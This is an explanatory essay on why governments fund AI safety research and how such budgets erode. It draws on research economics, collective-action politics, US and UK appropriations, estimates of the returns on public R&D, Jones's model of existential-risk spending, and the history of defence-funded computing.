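# Public funding for AI safety research and what wears it away

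## Why governments pay for research, and how a research budget shrinks

AI safety research is work to understand, measure and reduce the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend), evaluation (measuring what a system can do and how it tends to behave), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained model) and security research. Companies and private foundations pay for much of it. Governments pay for some, mainly through the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research.

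Governments have at various times paid generously for research on computers, energy, crops, disease and the hazards of new technologies. Some of those budgets grew for decades, while others shrank when attention moved on. Whether public AI safety research faces the same pressures as the budgets that shrank depends on why a government pays for research and who has a reason to defend the spending. It also depends on how a budget loses its value, which can happen even when the headline figure stays the same.

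### Why firms underinvest in knowledge

The usual economic case for public research money goes back to two papers, Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Arrow treated research as the production of information, which is hard to sell. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has it for nothing. If someone does buy it, he can copy it at almost no cost and compete with the seller.

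Patents reward discoverers for only part of the benefit their research creates. Arrow imagined a laboratory that discovers, after long tests, that some metal resists high heat. To reward the discoverer in full, the law would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, every inventor who tests related metals because of the first result, and everyone who profits from what those inventors find. No workable patent law does this. The rest of the benefit is a spillover, which goes to people who did not pay for the research.

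Arrow had two further reasons to expect too little private research. Research is risky, and no insurer will cover the risk, since a firm insured against failure would try less hard to succeed. Information also has increasing returns in use, because once it exists, supplying it to one more user costs almost nothing. The efficient price is therefore zero, but at that price a firm can't recover what it spent on the research. This makes published knowledge close to a textbook public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which is hard to withhold from people who don't pay. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because its results are used mainly in other people's research.

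The shortfall remains even under a perfect patent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a product costs 60 to make, competing firms sell it at 60, and the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price, or 40. An inventor finds a way to make it for 50. She can charge the firms a royalty of 10 on each of the 40 units and collect 400. If everyone had been free to use the method, the price would have dropped to 50 and customers would have gained 450. A monopolist with the same idea would have gained only 225, because he sells fewer units and the new profits would partly replace those he already had. The gap between the inventor's earnings and the possible gain grows with the size of the cost reduction. If the new method lowers the cost to 10, the inventor's best royalty earns her 2,025 out of a possible gain of 3,250. Arrow tentatively interpreted this pattern as a bias against major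 inventions.

Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body not run for profit, has to finance research. In principle, the research budget should grow until the last pound spent does as much good as it would elsewhere. In practice, he thought the most one could hope for was to estimate future returns from past ones. This is difficult in safety research, where a success may be an accident that never happens.

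Nelson later had doubts about this framing. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he complained that "markets do this badly" is at best half an explanation of why universities do it. He still held that universities and public laboratories suit basic research, because they are far more accustomed to publishing their findings than business laboratories are. But he had come to see that most modern research, including most university research, is in fields with a practical purpose, and he counted computer science among them. He had also assumed in 1959 that nobody could patent basic science, and the courts proved him wrong. So the law partly determines which knowledge firms can keep to themselves, and this can change over time.

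A more radical objection is that science would do better without any government support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reviews a 1996 book by Terence Kealey that makes this claim. Arrow's argument cannot refute it by itself, because a government may do even worse than a failing market. Arrow himself passed on a colleague's warning that governments avoid risky projects and centralise too much. Evidence on the returns from public research bears on the dispute more directly than theory does.

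The case for public money is stronger when a technology is widely used. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the usual definition of a general-purpose technology in 1995. It spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Much of the gain from a better chip goes to firms that build products around chips, so the chipmaker invests less than it would if it collected the full gain. AI fits the definition fairly well. If it does, the same problem applies to better ways of checking whether a model will behave as intended. A hospital, a bank and a power company would each gain from such a method, but the laboratory that developed it cannot charge them all.

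### Research, tests and standards

Some of the work that governments fund as AI safety is not research in Arrow's sense. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) describes NIST's job as advancing measurement science, standards and technology. The same overview describes NSF's job, by contrast, as supporting basic research and education.

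When an institute tests whether one company's model can help someone break into a computer network, the results lose most of their value when the company replaces the model. If the institute invents a better test, anyone can reuse it. A standard is also free to use, but it does little until buyers or regulators adopt it. The market-failure argument applies most directly to new methods. The better argument for publicly funded testing of a particular product is independence, because buyers and governments have reason to distrust a seller's own results. In practice, testing and inventing methods overlap, because people who want to test a new kind of system often have to invent the test first. The distinction still matters when money is short, because tests are tied to release dates and ministers are waiting for the results. Long-term research lacks these pressures, so an institute can easily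 keep testing and cut the research.

### Who defends a benefit that everyone shares

A programme may have nobody to fight for it even if it does more good than it costs. The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that large groups with a common interest mostly fail to act on it, even when every member is rational and all agree on the goal. Each member reasons that his own contribution will make no noticeable difference, and that he will benefit anyway if others succeed. Small groups can overcome this, but large ones need compulsion or a separate reward that only contributors receive. For example, a union or professional body may attract members by offering them services, and lobby as well. Olson called large groups that have neither compulsion nor such rewards "forgotten groups", and gave taxpayers, consumers and people with an interest in peace as examples.

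In a 1971 appendix, Olson added that the unpatentable benefits of pure research can reach almost the whole earth, while a government has reason to count only those inside its own borders. It will therefore fund less research than the world would want. This applies with some force to AI safety, since a method published in London is equally useful in California.

Olson's logic has a gap, which he acknowledged in the same appendix. Politicians who want votes may take up the cause of a group that has never organised, provided its members vote. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on a Princeton website, adds that the politicians must expect voters to notice what happened and attribute it to them.

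James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, turned these ideas into a grid that sorts policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many. The names of the four cells below are Wilson's, as reported in DeLong's *Models of Regulation* (1982). The examples come from *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a Stanford GSB lecture slide.

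| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing a tax loophole) |
| Costs fall on many | Client politics (river and harbour works) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Client politics is good for a budget because the recipients lobby hard and taxpayers hardly notice. In entrepreneurial politics, the opponents are few and alert while the beneficiaries are many and inattentive, so the policy needs a politician or campaigner to take it up. In majoritarian politics, few people are organised on either side.

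AI safety research seems to belong in the majoritarian cell, because each taxpayer pays a little and everyone becomes slightly safer, but one can argue for other cells because part of the work also helps sell products. A company that wants a bank to let an AI agent move money has to show that the agent is reliable, and research on reliability helps it do so. To that extent the benefits go to a handful of developers, who might lobby for the budget. But those developers would also have reason to pay for such research themselves, and public money might then only replace theirs, which economists call crowding out. Public funding is therefore hardest to justify for the research that has the best-placed defenders.

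Research that leads to regulation belongs in another cell. If a public institute shows that a class of models is dangerous and a legislature restricts those models, a few large companies bear the costs, which gives them a motive to oppose the institute.

Averted disasters are the hardest part to place in Wilson's grid. Nobody knows whom a disaster would have hurt, so no one knows that the research saved them. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes the same point about future victims of gun violence, who cannot organise because they do not yet know who they are. DeLong mentions in a footnote that another reviewer asked Wilson about the common case in which no one can tell how costs and benefits will fall, which has no cell in the grid. The Princeton chapter drops Wilson's test, arguing that politics itself shapes who benefits and who bears the costs, and uses only which side has organised.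 By that test, the AI companies count as organised and the potential victims do not.

The part of AI safety research with the best claim to public money is probably best read as having majoritarian politics, with university laboratories and other grant recipients as a small client group. If so, money would probably arrive after a frightening event, when voters are watching, and be easy to remove later. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, noted that Wilson's scheme classifies changes in policy, and a cut is also a change. If a government cuts a small safety programme, the public loses a protection it cannot see, and only the researchers are sure to complain.

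### How the money is granted

In the United States, a research budget is set in several stages, and a reader who confuses them will see cuts that never happened and miss some that did. An agency first sends its plans to its department, which forwards them to the White House budget office. The president then sends Congress a request. Congress may separately pass an authorisation, a law that creates a programme and states how much may be spent on it, but only an appropriation provides money, usually for one year. When appropriations are late, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running, usually at last year's level. This hurts new programmes most, because they may have had no funding the year before.

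*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows how much a president's request can differ from what Congress provides. For fiscal year 2026, the president requested $707.2 million for NIST's research line, compared with $857.2 million the year before. Congress provided $843.9 million. The administration also requested nothing for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a NIST programme that helps manufacturers adopt new technology, but Congress gave it $175 million, the same as before. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration has again requested nothing for the programme for 2027.

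Even after Congress appropriates money, an agency may have to wait to spend it. The White House budget office releases the money in instalments and can review the agency's spending plan first. A 1974 law lets a president withhold funds for 45 days of congressional session while he asks Congress to cancel them. Any delay leaves less of the fiscal year in which to spend the money. Fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, but President Trump did not sign the appropriation that covers NIST until 23 January 2026. When Gates and Szakal presented their figures on 27 March, almost half the fiscal year had passed and NIST's spending plan was still under executive review.

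The British process has fewer stages. In a spending review, the Treasury negotiates a budget with each department and fixes it for several years, with separate limits for day-to-day spending and investment. Parliament votes on the money each year but almost never changes the amounts. The department divides its total among its programmes and institutes, and can change the split between reviews without a public vote. A British institute therefore doesn't have to compete for funding every year, as it would in Congress, but it depends heavily on one minister and one negotiation. The Treasury also sets the limits in cash, so if prices rise faster than it forecast, the department has to cover the extra cost.

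### Five kinds of erosion

Budget erosion here means any loss in what a programme can do. The most obvious kind is an enacted cut, but even that can be hard to see when the total budget is growing. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from Gates and Szakal. An earmark is money within an agency's budget that legislators direct to a named local project.

| NIST budget as enacted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
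|---|---|---|---|
| Research line | 857.2 | 857.2 | 843.9 |
| Earmarks | 303.0 | 0 | 663.2 |
| Whole agency | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | 1,847.1 |

Between 2025 and 2026, NIST's total funding rose by 60%, almost entirely because of earmarks, while the money for its own research fell by 1.5%. NIST planned to protect a few priorities, including cybersecurity and critical and emerging technologies, and spread the cut over everything else.

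Inflation shrinks a research budget without any decision to cut it if the budget is held in flat cash, meaning the same sum each year. If a budget is 100 a year and costs grow by 3% annually, it buys what 97 bought at the start after one year, what 86 bought after five, and what about 74 bought after ten (100 ÷ 1.03¹⁰). The programme has then lost about a quarter of its value, and a minister who wanted to restore it in the tenth year would have to ask for a 34% rise, which would look extravagant. NIST's research line shows the same effect on a smaller scale. If costs rose by 3% a year, the $843.9 million of 2026 was worth about $795 million in 2024 money, a loss of 7%, and the enacted cut explains only about a fifth of that loss.

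Approved money can also go unspent. A late appropriation, a slow review of the spending plan or a hiring freeze leaves an agency with only a few months to spend a full year's money. Any one-year money it has not committed by the end of the year lapses. British departments may carry forward only a limited part of an underspend. This loss appears only in the accounts of what the agency spent, so anyone who compares approved budgets from year to year will miss it.

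A programme may keep its money, and so look healthy on paper, but lose its people or its purpose. This happens when experienced staff leave and the institute cannot replace them, or when a new minister tells it to study something else. Olson mentions Max Weber's observation that an organisation can outlive its purpose for some time because an official is making a living from it.

Finally, the cost of the work can outgrow the budget, even one that keeps up with general inflation. The main costs of AI safety research are computing and the pay of researchers whom companies also want to hire. Suppose these costs rise by 10% a year. After ten years, a flat budget of 100 would buy only what about 39 buys today. A budget that rose by 3% a year to match general inflation would buy what about 52 buys today.

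## What public research has returned, and what that implies for safety research

A shrinking research budget matters only if the research was worth more than it cost. This is hard to measure because the benefits arrive years later, often in firms that had nothing to do with the original grant. Congress may also increase research funding just after a promising technology appears, when productivity might have risen without the extra money. A convincing estimate therefore needs changes in funding that were unrelated to how promising new technologies looked.

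### Evidence from the United States

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked for such changes in seventy years of budget records. They collected the research and development (R&D) appropriations of five agencies that account for about 90% of federal R&D spending: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and NSF. They found 257 large changes, and read committee reports, presidential speeches and newspapers to learn why Congress had made each one. They set aside 46 that were motivated by the state of the economy, such as a stimulus package or a cut to curb inflation. The rest had other aims, such as putting a man on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. They then followed productivity, meaning the output firms get from a given amount of labour and capital, for 15 years after each of these. They also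 controlled for earlier productivity, existing research and share prices, in case Congress had been responding to growth that was already under way.

Productivity did not rise for several years after an increase in non-defence R&D appropriations. It then climbed, and after 15 years it was about 0.2% higher for every 1% that the appropriations had added to the government's stock of R&D. The December 2025 version of the paper puts the gross return at 140 to 210% a year, so an extra dollar of research capital adds between $1.40 and $2.10 to annual output. In the official statistics, this capital loses about 16% of its value each year as knowledge goes out of date, and the government has to keep replacing it. If future gains are also discounted by 7% a year, the paper's preferred estimate of a 171% return gives $7.43 of benefit per dollar spent, or 1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16).

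The estimate depends heavily on the space race. Excluding NASA barely changes the central figure, but it widens the range that fits the data to between 62 and 401%. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s makes the result only marginally significant. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave a range of 150 to 300%. Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that these are averages for the whole postwar period and that future returns may differ. They found no reliable long-run gain from defence research, possibly because secrecy keeps the results from spreading.

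Dyèvre (2024), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, studied individual firms using their patents and accounts from 1950 to 2020. His thesis, *Essays in innovation and growth* (2024), describes the two sources of chance variation he used. The first is funding shocks at federal agencies, which affected some firms more than others because of the technologies they worked on. The second is the patent office's random assignment of applications to examiners. Some examiners are more lenient, so some firms happen to have more patented inventions around them to learn from. He found that a 1% fall in spillovers from public R&D lowers a firm's productivity growth by 0.03 to 0.08%. His January 2024 draft had put the effect at 0.17%, so the estimate more than halved in five months. The first method is also biased if agencies' budgets grew in fields that were about to boom anyway, and neither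 method captures knowledge that doesn't appear in patents.

A study of a single agency can be more certain about cause. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used quirks in the NIH's peer review rules. The NIH ranks applications within each review committee, so a research area may receive more or less money for reasons unrelated to its promise. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private firms. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), which summarises the same working paper, gives 3.1. But many patents are worth little, and some useful results, such as proof that a treatment fails, never lead to one. Health research may also be unusual. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, raises this worry about all studies of single programmes, however careful.

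*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) uses a thought experiment instead of chance variation. In it, the United States stops all innovation for one year and then resumes where it left off. The country saves a year's R&D spending, about 2.7% of GDP, but in every later year people are 1.8% poorer than they would have been. At a discount rate of 5%, that permanent loss is worth 36% of a year's GDP, so each dollar of R&D returns $13.30.

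This method assumes that growth would stop without R&D. Jones and Summers tried weakening that assumption. If the benefits take ten years to arrive, the return falls to $8.10. If new ideas are useless until firms buy new machines and buildings, and the cost of these is counted too, it falls to between $4 and $5.30. Other corrections raise the return, because GDP misses most of the value of longer lives and better products. They settled on about $5 as a conservative figure. It covers public and private R&D together, so a finance ministry cannot use it to judge whether public R&D does better or worse than the average.

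Recent American estimates are close to one another. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a 2025 Congressional Budget Office estimate of $7.60 per dollar of non-defence R&D and a 2025 estimate by Gazzani and colleagues of roughly $8. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all of this work uses postwar US history and the Budget Office used the same 7% discount rate. In *The impact of R&D policies*, Fornaro (2026) reviewed studies from about the last 20 years and concluded that public support raises private R&D, innovation and productivity. The estimates are less certain for outcomes further removed from the original spending.

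### The British figure of £8 per pound

The UK government's claim that £1 of public research brings £8 of net benefit comes from *The value of public R&D* (2025), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI is part of. DSIT used the figure the same day to present its own budgets in *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*.

DSIT built the £8 figure from other people's estimates rather than measuring it through a single experiment or a chance change in funding. Its main source is a study it commissioned, Frontier Economics' *Returns to Public R&D*, which found that £100 million of public R&D raises private-sector productivity by £40 million a year after six years. DSIT assumes this gain fades by 5% a year and counts it for 60 years. It also assumes each public pound attracts £2 of private research in the long run, which earns 20% a year for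 the firms and another 20% for everyone else. It then allows for the other investments that firms give up to do this research.

At the British government's usual discount rate of 3.5%, the direct gain on these assumptions is worth just under £4 per pound, before subtracting the pound itself. Most of the £8 must therefore come from the private research that the public money attracts. Fieldhouse and Mertens found a much weaker response in the United States, where an extra federal dollar of non-defence R&D capital brought at most 20 cents of private R&D capital. The direct gain also depends on the rate of fading, and at the American rate of 16% it would be worth about £1.70. DSIT's partial answer is that a study that assumed faster fading would also have found a higher initial return.

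DSIT applies the £8 figure only to large portfolios that represent the full breadth of British civil research, and does not use it in business cases for single programmes. A minister therefore cannot estimate the return on AISI's budget by multiplying it by eight. DSIT also lists AISI's work on the safeguards of leading AI systems among the benefits it left out of the figure for lack of sufficiently robust data.

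### The sceptics' case

The best-known case against public science is Terence Kealey's, in *The Economic Laws of Scientific Research*. Kealey, a British biochemist, pointed out that Britain industrialised, and the United States later overtook it, while their governments paid for very little research. Firms cannot copy discoveries for free, because they need their own scientists to understand them, so they have a reason to do research even when rivals can read the results. In his view, public money mostly displaces private money, and companies and philanthropists would fill the gap if governments withdrew.

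His point about copying is a good one, and it weakens Arrow's assumption that information is almost free to reuse. But it explains only why firms do some research, not whether they do enough. The historical argument is less persuasive. Nineteenth-century America could borrow from European universities, many of them state-funded, and it might have grown faster if it had funded science itself.

The newer studies address displacement more directly. If Kealey is right, private R&D should fall when Congress spends more. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that it rose slightly, and Azoulay and colleagues found that private patents rose. A defender of Kealey could reply that these studies track modest changes in a country where the government already funds a great deal of science, and that nobody has observed a modern economy without such funding. DSIT also cites a 2019 study of 22 rich countries by Van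 Elk and colleagues, whose results varied so much that they advised against applying one country's return to another.

Another doubt is whether additional funding would return as much as the average. A few triumphs, such as the research behind the internet, may account for a high average, while the next grant goes to a project that just missed the cut last year. Jones and Summers answer that funders are poor at predicting success. If funders can't tell good projects from bad ones in advance, the next project should be about as good as the average one. A project that promises its owner little profit may also still bring large benefits to others.

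This answer fits a mature field with many capable applicants better than a young one. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that extra appropriations produced more doctorates in science and engineering, but only after seven or eight years. A government that suddenly doubles a small field's budget may mainly raise salaries or pay for weaker projects. If a funder facing a small cut can drop its weakest projects first, the loss is smaller than the average return would imply. If it instead freezes hiring and lets people leave, it may lose its best researchers first, since they have the most job offers.

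### Harm avoided

None of these studies measured safety. Productivity data cover what firms produce, so they don't record disasters that were avoided. The data would still capture some benefits of AI safety research. If better tests let hospitals and banks use AI systems sooner, output rises, a benefit similar to the spillovers that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured. They think basic research may help explain the high public returns, since it receives 34 cents of each federal non-defence R&D dollar and 6 cents of each private one. Like basic research, new methods for evaluation or interpretability can be reused, far more than a routine test of one company's model can.

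Secrecy and delay could reduce the benefit. An institute that studies weapons risks, or tests unreleased models in confidence, can't publish everything it learns. Few outsiders can then build on the work, so most of its value has to come from the fixes the developer makes. Fieldhouse and Mertens found gains 8 to 15 years after the appropriation, and a safety method that takes that long to spread may come too late for the systems that need it.

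Analysts can sometimes put a price on avoided harm. DSIT reports that the British Antarctic Survey found the ozone hole early because it had been taking measurements for years, and that the early discovery saved the UK an estimated £6.1 billion in crop damage and skin cancer. Analysts could make that estimate because they knew roughly how ozone loss affects crops and skin. Nobody has a comparable model of what AI systems would do without a given piece of safety research, so analysts can only ask how much good the research would have to do to be worth its cost.

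### A break-even calculation

Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year and aims to prevent an accident or attack that would cost $1 trillion. It breaks even if it lowers the annual chance of that loss by 0.01 percentage points, which is the programme's cost divided by the loss ($100 million ÷ $1 trillion = 0.0001).

| Size of the loss | Fall in annual risk that pays for $100 million a year |
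|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 0.001 percentage points |

Whether 0.01 percentage points is a lot depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of the trillion-dollar loss is 1% a year, the programme has to remove a hundredth of that risk, which seems modest. If the chance is 0.1%, it has to remove a tenth. At 0.01% it has to remove the whole risk, and below that the programme can't pay for itself on this danger alone.

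The required reduction also depends on other assumptions. If the reduction comes ten years after the spending, a 5% discount rate raises the requirement to about 0.016 points. If one year's research lowers the risk immediately and for ten years, a reduction of about 0.0012 points in each year is enough. If the research has a one-in-ten chance of achieving anything, it must lower the risk by 0.1 points when it succeeds. A government that counts only domestic losses, and expects a quarter of the damage to fall at home, needs four times the reduction that the world as a whole would need.

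The calculation gives a target for reducing risk, but no evidence that anyone has met it. A supporter and an opponent of the programme can accept all the arithmetic and still disagree about whether $100 million would reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Experience won't settle the matter, because a reduction of that size means one fewer disaster every 10,000 years on average. The programme could even increase the risk if a faulty test persuades people to trust a dangerous system. Researchers can check whether developers fix the weaknesses an institute finds, whether other laboratories use its methods, and whether a system that passes its tests behaves well in use. Good results on all three would make a reduction in risk more believable, but wouldn't show how large it is.

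### Jones's model of existential risk

The reduction in risk needed to justify spending becomes tiny when the possible loss is everyone's life. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, even without considering the interests of distant generations. Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (not Benjamin Jones, Summers's co-author) built a model along these lines in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

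One person stands for the whole population. She divides her income between consumption and efforts to reduce a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a period of about ten years. If she spends x, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if she spends nothing, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. She spends until another dollar spent on reducing the risk would do her only as much good as a dollar of consumption. In his baseline, Jones assumes that the initial risk is 1%, that money can remove half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, as US agencies do, which is about 180 years of average consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

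With these inputs, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. Jones also drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, including a risk between zero and 2%, and optimal spending averaged more than 8%. In most cases, spending at least 1% was worthwhile. Spending nothing was best mainly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Klement's investment newsletter, *preventing the terminator scenario*, reports that the paper also finds a figure of 5.9% if the spending is less effective and 29.5% if future generations count.

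The percentages are high because the value of a life is high. To someone whose life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than American GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Published criticism has focused on the inputs. A column carried by DT Next describes the figures for the chance that AI wipes out humanity as "estimates, or guesstimates". Jones's figure of 1% is lower than the median answer in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But these answers are opinions, and no comparable survey exists on how effective the spending is. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right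 number was.

The March 2025 draft also seems to have a problem with its units. By Jones's own figures, removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP. The draft appears to measure the value of life in years of income and the cost of spending in ten-year periods, which makes the spending look ten times as productive as it is. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP, or $85,000 a head, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a head. Even the first dollar would return only about 40 cents. Jones still maintains in the abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

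The right budget could still be above zero. In Jones's formula, the first million dollars achieves hardly more than a million spent after several billion, but in practice people would probably try the cheapest and most promising measures first. His simpler estimate assumes that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. This gives 1.8% of GDP, and dividing by ten to correct the units leaves about 0.18%, or roughly $50 billion a year for the United States. The formula's assumption about effectiveness gives a budget of zero and the simpler one gives $50 billion, but neither assumption is based on data.

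Either figure would cover every way of reducing the risk, including security, regulation and slower deployment, so a government that accepted Jones's reasoning would still have to decide how much of the money to spend on research.

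## Computing and early artificial intelligence: research carried by defence budgets

The first public money for computers came from the US armed forces, which needed machines that could help design hydrogen bombs and track Soviet bombers. Nobody justified the spending by calculating a return. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, the government spent three times as much on computer research and development in 1950 as all of industry did. Federal spending on computer science research then rose from under $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995. The Department of Defense provided about 60% of the money from 1976 to 1995.

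### The armed forces as customer and patron

The biggest early project was SAGE, a network of radars and computers for detecting Soviet bombers. It grew out of Whirlwind, a Navy flight simulator begun in 1944 that MIT engineers turned into a general-purpose computer. By 1949, Whirlwind was taking nearly 65% of the Office of Naval Research's mathematics budget, and the Navy planned to cut its funding from $1.15 million a year to $250,000. Whirlwind survived because George Valley, an MIT physicist who chaired a committee on air defence, persuaded the Air Force to pay for it. The National Research Council puts the cost of SAGE at between $8 billion and $12 billion. SAGE was out of date when its last centre opened in 1963, because missiles were by then the main threat. The computer industry gained more from SAGE than air defence did. IBM earned over $500 million from building SAGE's 56 computers,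 and Whirlwind's magnetic memory remained the industry's main type until 1973.

Military orders also reduced the risk of private research, a risk Arrow thought no insurer would cover. IBM built its 701 computer in the early 1950s partly because it expected the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore to buy at least one each.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, called DARPA from 1972) to prevent further surprises. Its computing office opened in 1962 with $9 million and had $23 million by 1970. J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist and the office's first director, wanted people to use computers interactively, as tools for thinking. The official purpose of Project MAC, a $25 million programme at MIT, was military command and control, but Licklider's aims for it were much wider. His managers needed the approval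 of only two superiors to start a project, and their grants ran for several years. Unlike NSF's managers, they could concentrate the money on a few universities without having to spread it across the country.

The same office paid for ARPANET, the network from which the internet developed. In *Amount of funding from ARPA?*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Press (2009) put ARPANET's cost at $25 million. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, replied with a higher estimate, but his also included radio and satellite networks and later internet work (Cerf, 2009). Press put the cost of the backbone of NSFNET, the civilian network that followed, at $57.9 million. NSF shut down that backbone in 1995, when commercial services were expanding rapidly.

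Commercial success often came decades after the research. The dates below are from the National Research Council.

| Technology | Federally funded research | Commercial success |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical user interface | 1960s | 1990s |
| Shading of three-dimensional images | 1960s | 1990s, in consumer products |
| Computer networks | early 1970s | early 1990s, as the internet |
| Recognition of continuous speech | early 1970s | 1997, on personal computers |

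These delays are longer than the 8 to 15 years after which Fieldhouse and Mertens found productivity gains, and they help explain why firms held back. IBM and AT&T started small AI programmes in the 1950s, then scaled them back when they saw that basic research might take more than a decade to earn a return. By 1979, the government was paying for only 15% of computer research and development. But companies spent most of their money on developing products, so the government still paid for about 40% of the research in the early 1980s. The National Research Council acknowledges that none of this shows what would have happened without public money.

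### Ruttan's thesis

Vernon Ruttan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, thought computing was typical in its reliance on defence. He had already concluded that government helped develop almost every general-purpose technology in which the United States was competitive, and he then noticed how much of that help came from defence. His *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* reviews the aircraft, nuclear power, computer, semiconductor, internet and space industries and argues that each would have developed much later without military research and purchases. In his 2006 book of the same title, he added that defence was unlikely to produce revolutionary technologies again without a major war. The Center for Global Development notes that he also asked whether the country could raise enough money for the next such technology without a war or the threat of one.

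A defence ministry has advantages as a patron of research. It uses the results itself, so it has a reason to pay even if nobody else benefits. Legislators who fear an enemy are reluctant to cut the defence budget, and contractors such as IBM have a stake in the spending.

*Review article*, in the Economics of Peace and Security Journal, describes Ruttan's research as too casual to support his conclusions, and points out that he covered only the United States after the Second World War. The six technologies he chose had also all succeeded, so they tell us little about how often defence research fails. In the 1980s, the Pentagon spent more than $900 million on a programme to bring commercial advances in chips into military electronics, but few new chips reached military systems. A smaller DARPA chip programme did much better, leading to new processor designs and to companies such as Sun Microsystems.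 DARPA let universities publish their results and pursue work with only indirect military uses, while the larger programme restricted publication and required direct relevance to defence.

Other technologies fit the thesis badly. AT&T developed telephone technology mainly for civilian customers, whose bills paid for the research. Its Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, and the Pentagon paid for only about a quarter of the transistor research there in the 1950s. IBM invented the relational database but was slow to sell it because it would have competed with IBM's existing products. NSF then paid for a project at Berkeley that spread the technology. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a European physics laboratory. The federal government has also spent more on biology than on computing, so defence is not the only rationale that can sustain a research budget.

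One early episode supports Ruttan. The National Bureau of Standards, the civilian agency that later became NIST, built the country's first working stored-program electronic computer in 1950. In the mid-1950s it lost much of its research funding, after disputes over science policy and over its finding that a battery additive was useless, which had angered the manufacturer. The Bureau then lost its lead in computing. It had the technical skill but no military patron committed to sustaining its computing research.

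Ruttan is probably right that defence money sped up the development of computing by years, since the armed forces paid for it when there was hardly a market. Counterexamples refute his stronger claim that general-purpose technologies depend on defence.

### ALPAC and machine translation

Defence and intelligence agencies were also quick to drop research that disappointed them. In the 1950s and early 1960s, they and NSF paid for work on translating Russian by computer. By 1964 the sponsors were worried about slow progress and set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). It reported in 1966 that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and it saw no prospect of improvement soon. The government had spent about $20 million on the field in a decade.

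The committee only gave advice, and the agencies acted on the negative half of it. The report also had a positive message about combining linguistics with computing, according to the blog post *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008). The committee wanted more research of that kind, as well as tools to help human translators.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, wrote that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years, and that researchers learned to keep quiet about an interest in the subject. In a later history, *Machine Translation*, Hutchins put the gap at a decade. The committee's comparison with human translators was a fair test of whether to buy the systems of 1966, but a poor test of whether to pay for research that might take another thirty years.

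### The Mansfield Amendment

The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Pentagon from funding research without a "direct or apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Senator Mike Mansfield objected more to the source of the money than to the amount. The Pentagon was planning to give university research $311 million, compared with $277 million from the National Science Foundation, and Physics Today quoted him as saying that scientists should not have to depend on the military for so much.

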